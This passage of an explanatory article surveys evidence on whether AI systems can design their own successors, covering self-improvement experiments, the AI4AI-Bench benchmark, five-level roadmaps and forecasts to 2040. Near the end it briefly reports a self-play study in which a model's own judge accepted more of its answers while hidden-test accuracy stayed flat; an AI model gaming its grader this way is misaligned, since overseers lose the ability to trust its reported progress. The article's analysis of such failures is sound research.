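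where q is the score of the model that each designer produces from the starting model S with compute C. Suppose the old designer raised a model's score from 60 to 64, and the new one then raised it from 64 to 67. The gain shrank from 4 points to 3, so the new designer looks worse. But improvements may get harder to find as the score rises. If the new designer reaches 66 when it also starts from 60, G is 2 and it is the better designer.

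Few studies run this test. Zihan Chen and colleagues read 114 papers, including 90 that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to select changes, and only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole loop. Among 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four compared the earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

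### Why a faster small model is not enough

Karpathy's agent cut nanochat's training time by 11%, a result that meets few of the conditions for a model designing its successor. The agent chose the changes, but Karpathy set the goal and decided to try them on a larger model. That model only matches GPT-2, so it could not take over any of the agent's research. Its CORE score covers a fairly broad range of tasks but cannot show whether the same changes would help a model that writes code or plans experiments.

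Faster training produces an equally capable model in less time. Getting a more capable model requires using the saved time to train longer or to train a larger network, and the advantage may shrink as the training run or network grows.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to designing a successor, because a Gemini model sped up the full-scale training of a model of its own class. But it cut training time by only 1%, and the faster code did not change what the network learned. The claim that a model improved its own training can therefore be true even if the system is far from designing a successor.

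### A model that adds a layer to itself

The AI company doubleAI has tried a more direct experiment. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a training run and changes the network while it learns. The agent follows four steps:

1. Read the network's internal values to find what it is failing to learn.
2. Write small programs that might supply the missing ability, and rank them.
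3. Insert the best program into the network as a "code layer".
4. Let gradient descent train the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer.

For the first step, the agent devised its own measure of what the network lacks, which doubleAI calls the phantom gradient.

A code layer can apply an exact rule to any input, whereas an ordinary layer learns its rule from examples and may fail on inputs unlike them. On CLRS-Text, a text version of the CLRS algorithm benchmark, a normally trained transformer handled the problem sizes in its training data but failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. This is good evidence that an agent can fix a weakness that more training does not, though the benchmark's algorithms are easy to write as short programs.

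In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model it worked on. It used a code layer that reads the model's hidden states, the values its units take while it works on a problem. Its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64% to 71%.

The starting score of 64% is surprisingly low. LayerLens, an evaluation company, measured 96.7% on AIME 2026 for the earlier DeepSeek V4 Flash. If AIME and HMMT count equally, a model with that AIME score would have to score about 31% on HMMT to average 64%, which is unlikely for such similar contests. doubleAI probably tested the model with less reasoning or under other restrictions. The code layer may therefore have recovered accuracy that the model could already reach by reasoning for longer. A comparison using the same amount of compute would test this.

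The gain may also depend on just a few problems. AIME has 30 problems a year, so if HMMT adds about as many, seven percentage points is about four problems.

DeepSeek changed a model of its own class, in this case itself, and partly chose the change, although doubleAI set up the experiment. But the model had already finished its original training, so the result does not show that a full-scale training run with such a layer would produce a better model. Two mathematics contests are also a narrow test, and a higher score on them does not show that the altered model would design better layers.

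#### Changing weights or tools instead

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a model directly edits its weights but not its architecture. According to *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, a 27-billion-parameter model gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and kept improving for eight rounds. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7% to 70%. Small models gained nothing or got worse. Eight rounds of gains are better evidence that improvements accumulate than a single gain would be, but a rising score alone does not show that the model also became better at editing.

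Other systems improve the software around a model. The startup Weco had one agent, AIDE², rewrite another agent's code for eight days without supervision, while the underlying language model stayed the same. AIDE² kept seven successive improvements, which also helped on unseen tasks. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that there was no evidence that the improved agent was better at improving agents.

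### AI4AI-Bench

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a narrower skill, improving the algorithm that trains a model. Its ten tasks each start from a research project with working code, and they cover methods such as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and pruning (removing weights from a trained model). In each task, an agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code and can run a quick test as often as it likes. The researchers then run the rewritten code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator that the agent never sees. They run the original code the same way for comparison.

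The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues put them on a common scale where 0 means the model has learned nothing useful, 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1 is the theoretical optimum. A result x that beats the original gets

$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{x - x_{\text{original}}}{x_{\text{optimum}} - x_{\text{original}}}$$

For perplexity, x is its natural logarithm. In the pruning task, the original code has a perplexity of 53.4, so x is 3.98. An agent that lowers the perplexity to 16.2 reduces x to 2.79, which is 30% of the way to zero, and scores 0.37.

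The 29 combinations of model and reasoning setting averaged 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250 across its settings. These scores understate how well the agents did, because the optimum is often impossible to reach. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require predicting every word with certainty. It is more informative to compare the agents' code with the original algorithm. Of 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1. In 19 of those, the agent left no usable model, and in the other 105, the new code did worse than the original, often only slightly.

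Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what the agents changed. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 only adjusted the run, such as its length, hyperparameters or which saved model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for instance through its loss function or update rule. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes may explain only part of the gap. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns was 8% at the lowest reasoning setting and 64% at the highest.

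The most successful change was in a task that trains a model to solve Sokoban puzzles. With the original reinforcement-learning code, the model solved 17% of them. Several agents instead generated puzzles, computed the best moves and trained the model to imitate them, and their models solved all or nearly all of the test puzzles. This was sensible, but it depends on computing the best moves, which nobody can do for designing a new AI model.

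AI4AI-Bench lets agents choose what to change, and it tests their code in longer runs than they could run during the search. But most of its test models have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, each task has one main score, and no resulting model goes on to do research. It also mainly tests training algorithms, so an agent could do well on every task without inventing an architecture.

### Other ways to draw the line

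*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an older scheme by Roman Yampolskiy that classes neural architecture search as "weak" self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a system improves its performance within a fixed method, so its gains eventually shrink. In "strong" self-improvement, the system also gets better at improving itself. The paper concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

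*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Hao Wu, Qingsong Wen and colleagues, reached a slightly more favorable conclusion. It found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. But the studies it reviewed do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

That month, 35 Chinese researchers published a five-level roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarizes the levels:

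| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at Level 5. The levels describe what an AI controls, and a system could rewrite its own improvement process without making it better, so a Level 5 rating does not mean that a system can design its successor. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. The roadmap therefore requires less independence than Anthropic's definition, in which a system designs and develops its successor "fully autonomously".

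AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for speed, cost and staffing. One sign of OpenAI's "Critical" level is sustained progress from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold is fully automating a team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. A company could reach either threshold through faster coding and experiments, without a model that invents architectures.

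### What still stands in the way

#### Few full-scale trials

A full-scale training run uses so much compute that even a large company can do only a few. ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs on tiny models. At two full-scale runs a year, testing that many would take almost 900 years. Even if a model proposes excellent designs, testing them may be delayed by a lack of compute. Anthropic's prediction that AI could eventually build its successor includes the condition "given enough compute".

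One counter-argument is that better designs reduce the cost of later trials. If ten successive generations each cut training time by 11%, as Karpathy's agent did once, the same hardware could complete

$$\frac{1}{(1 - 0.11)^{10}} \approx 3.2$$

times as many runs. Live Science reports that researchers hope self-improvement will help with the rising cost of AI development (Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes this as the motive for the five-level roadmap). Chi and colleagues add that faster code eventually reaches the limits of the chip and that the supply of human text is finite, whereas a better learning rule helps every later run. But easy improvements may run out, and companies may spend the savings on larger models instead of more trials. A company can also test a new design in a run it had already planned, though a failure would then delay a product.

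#### Imperfect small tests

Teams have to use small tests to choose designs for full-scale runs, but the designs' rankings can change with scale. AI4AI-Bench shows that there are problems besides the difference in size. Although its agents could test their ideas repeatedly, many submitted code that did worse than the original in the final test, which used a longer run.

The counter-argument is that a company does not need a perfect ranking of designs, because it can use scaling curves to choose which ones to train in its largest runs. This works well for gradual changes but is less reliable for a design whose benefit appears only in large models, as apparently happened with the models that edited their own weights.

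#### Architecture depends on everything around it

When a company changes a model's architecture, it usually changes other parts of its system too. A new layer may need different training data, a different learning rate and new code to run quickly on the chips. It also has to work with post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. A design with the lowest loss in pretraining could still perform worse than other designs after post-training, or cost too much to serve to users. The September survey lists such interacting updates as a central constraint on self-improvement.

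doubleAI found that code layers added during training behaved differently from the same layers put in place at the start. If that also happens in large models, a company would have to repeat the way the network grew, rather than just copy the winning layout into a new run.

Agents may be well suited to this problem because they can change many parts together. doubleAI's agent can alter the data, the objective, the update rule and the architecture in one run, and AlphaEvolve has written faster code for specific chips. But a joint search has many more combinations to test, which makes the shortage of full-scale trials worse.

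#### Broad evaluation takes time

A new model needs testing on coding, mathematics, long texts, safety and much else. Checking whether it is a better researcher than its predecessor takes even longer, because both models have to complete comparable research projects. 虎嗅网 cites a study, RSI Tax, in which verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement.

Software offers the fastest route because a program can test code immediately, and the five-level roadmap predicts that coding will lead for this reason. Models can also grade work that has no simple right answer, but a grader may share the weaknesses of the model it grades. Zihan Chen and colleagues describe a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Better statistical rules can help with errors caused by reusing the same test.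 One such method, REUSE, cut the share of wrongly accepted changes from as much as 20.7% to zero in live experiments. These methods make short tests more reliable, but they do not shorten a research project that takes months.

### Forecasts

In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a forecast in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo gave theirs in a November debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

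| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI research without people, by a system that could plausibly build its own successor | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | A fully automated AI researcher | Goal for March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
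| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Clark gives a 30% chance by 2027 and argues mainly from trends in benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, which tests how well AI handles real software problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further." The trends are strong evidence that agents will do more of the coding and experiments, but weaker evidence about full-scale design, because most benchmark tasks are short and have answers that a program can check.

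Clark's forecast also doesn't specify whether the successor would be a better researcher than the model that built it. Anthropic is more cautious than Clark about how much people will hand over to AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that in the scenario the company considers most likely, AI keeps speeding up software engineering but people still control model research.

OpenAI's date is a target with no probability attached. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes the target as the next step after the "research intern" that the company announced on schedule in September. An automated researcher could meet the target by running whole projects, even if people still chose the company's direction, supplied the compute and approved each new model.

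Erdil's 2040 date for "full automation" probably covers far more than AI research. Erdil predicts that robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which suggests that the term includes physical work. The 20% estimate for an intelligence explosion is therefore a better comparison with Clark's, although an intelligence explosion requires more than building one successor. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge.

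Current models still lack some basic learning abilities, which is one reason to expect a longer wait. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts that this limits their usefulness at work but still expects superintelligence by 2030. The disagreement is partly about whether AI can do enough research to remove such weaknesses before it can work as flexibly as a person.
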